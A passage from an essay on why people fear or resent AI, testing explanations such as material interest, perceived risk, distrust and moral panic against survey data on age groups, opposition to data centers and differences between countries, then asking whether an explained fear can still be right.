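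The definition also requires knowing that an alarm is out of proportion before calling it a moral panic. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made this complaint in 1986 about a well-known study of street robbery. Nobody knows how large the risk from superintelligence is, so nobody can tell whether the alarm about it is out of proportion. People can compare fears about electricity bills and water use with actual figures, and some of those complaints are exaggerated while others are not.

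Panics tend to come and go quickly, but general concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, though opposition to local data centers rose quickly in 2026. More people fear job losses than extinction, so if AI executives have spread alarm, their forecasts of unemployment probably contributed more than their talk of extinction.

### Testing the explanations on the same facts

Three findings help test whether an explanation of why people fear or resent AI holds beyond the cases that suggested it. Concern about AI has risen among adults under 30 while falling among people in their fifties and early sixties. Opposition to local data centers is about the same among people who use AI heavily and people who never do. People in South Korea and China are far less likely to be worried about AI than people in the United States.

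| Explanation | Young adults | Data centers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material interest | Good fit | Partial fit | Partial fit |
| Perceived risk | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Distrust | Partial fit | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Moral conviction | Unclear | Poor fit | Hardly tested |
| Moral panic | Poor fit | Partial fit | Hardly tested |

Material interest best explains young people's attitude to AI. They are looking for the entry-level jobs that AI seems to affect most, and they have become more pessimistic about jobs than the public as a whole. Moral panic is a poor explanation because in Cohen's case, and in the alarms about comic books and video games, older people worried about what the young were doing, whereas young people now worry for themselves about a tool many of them use. Distrust could also explain their attitude, but only if it has grown faster among them than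 among 60-year-olds.

The most informative finding about opposition to data centers is that it differs little between people who use AI and people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that people's use of AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed data centers in the summer. If a general moral objection to AI caused the opposition, non-users should be clearly more opposed, because people with that objection use AI less. The gap between non-users and heavy users is small enough to be chance. Slovic's theory fits this result better, since people who choose to use a chatbot may still object to a data center they did not choose to live beside. Distrust of developers and officials would also affect both users and non-users. So would higher electricity bills, but people over 65, who are more likely to own a home and pay its bills, object less than people under 30.

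None of these explanations accounts very well for differences between countries. AI is equally new everywhere, so Slovic's theory could explain the differences only if people in some countries felt more in control of it. Trust seems to matter. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 percent of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 percent in Greece, one of the more worried countries. But people in Japan are not especially afraid of AI, even though their trust in institutions is among the lowest in surveys by Edelman, a public relations firm. Material interest would suggest more worry in rich countries, where the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs, compared with 26 percent in the poorest. But South Korea is an exception, since it is rich and its people are unusually calm about AI.

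The order of countries also depends on the question. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked about AI in jobs such as judge, doctor and journalist. Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. They attribute this fear to a mismatch between the qualities people think a job requires, such as sincerity or warmth, and those they think AI can have. People in two countries could therefore trust AI equally and still disagree about AI judges, because they expect different things of a judge.

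### Whether an explained fear can still be right

A fear can be accurate even if it is selfish or emotional. The croppers had an obvious interest in opposing shearing frames, and they were right about what the frames would do to them. Thompson reports that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, when 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers were out of work. Machines like these later helped make Britain much richer, so stopping the frames might have been bad for the country even though the croppers' fear was accurate.

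If Americans fear AI only because it is new, they would fear a harmless new technology equally, and their fear would be poor evidence of a threat. But some of the features that Slovic identified are relevant to actual danger. A new technology has no safety record, and people who cannot control a hazard cannot protect themselves from it. Slovic thought the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts missed by counting deaths.

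People's circumstances influence optimism about AI as well as fear of it. An investor who owns Nvidia shares has a financial interest in believing that AI is safe, and a chief executive may have come to see building it as a moral mission. Anyone who discounts an illustrator's fears because of such motives should also discount the investor's hopes, and then look at the payroll data and safety tests.

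Data on employment and safety cannot refute a moral objection to AI, such as the view that a machine should never sentence a person to prison. According to Inzlicht's introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable but asks whether it is. One defense of absolute rules appeals to consequences. Baron and Leshner give the example of terrorism. Nearly every terrorist believes that his cause justifies an exception, and nearly all have been wrong, so people do better to allow no exceptions. A similar argument for refusing AI judges would have to show that governments are just as bad at recognizing when an AI judge is safe.
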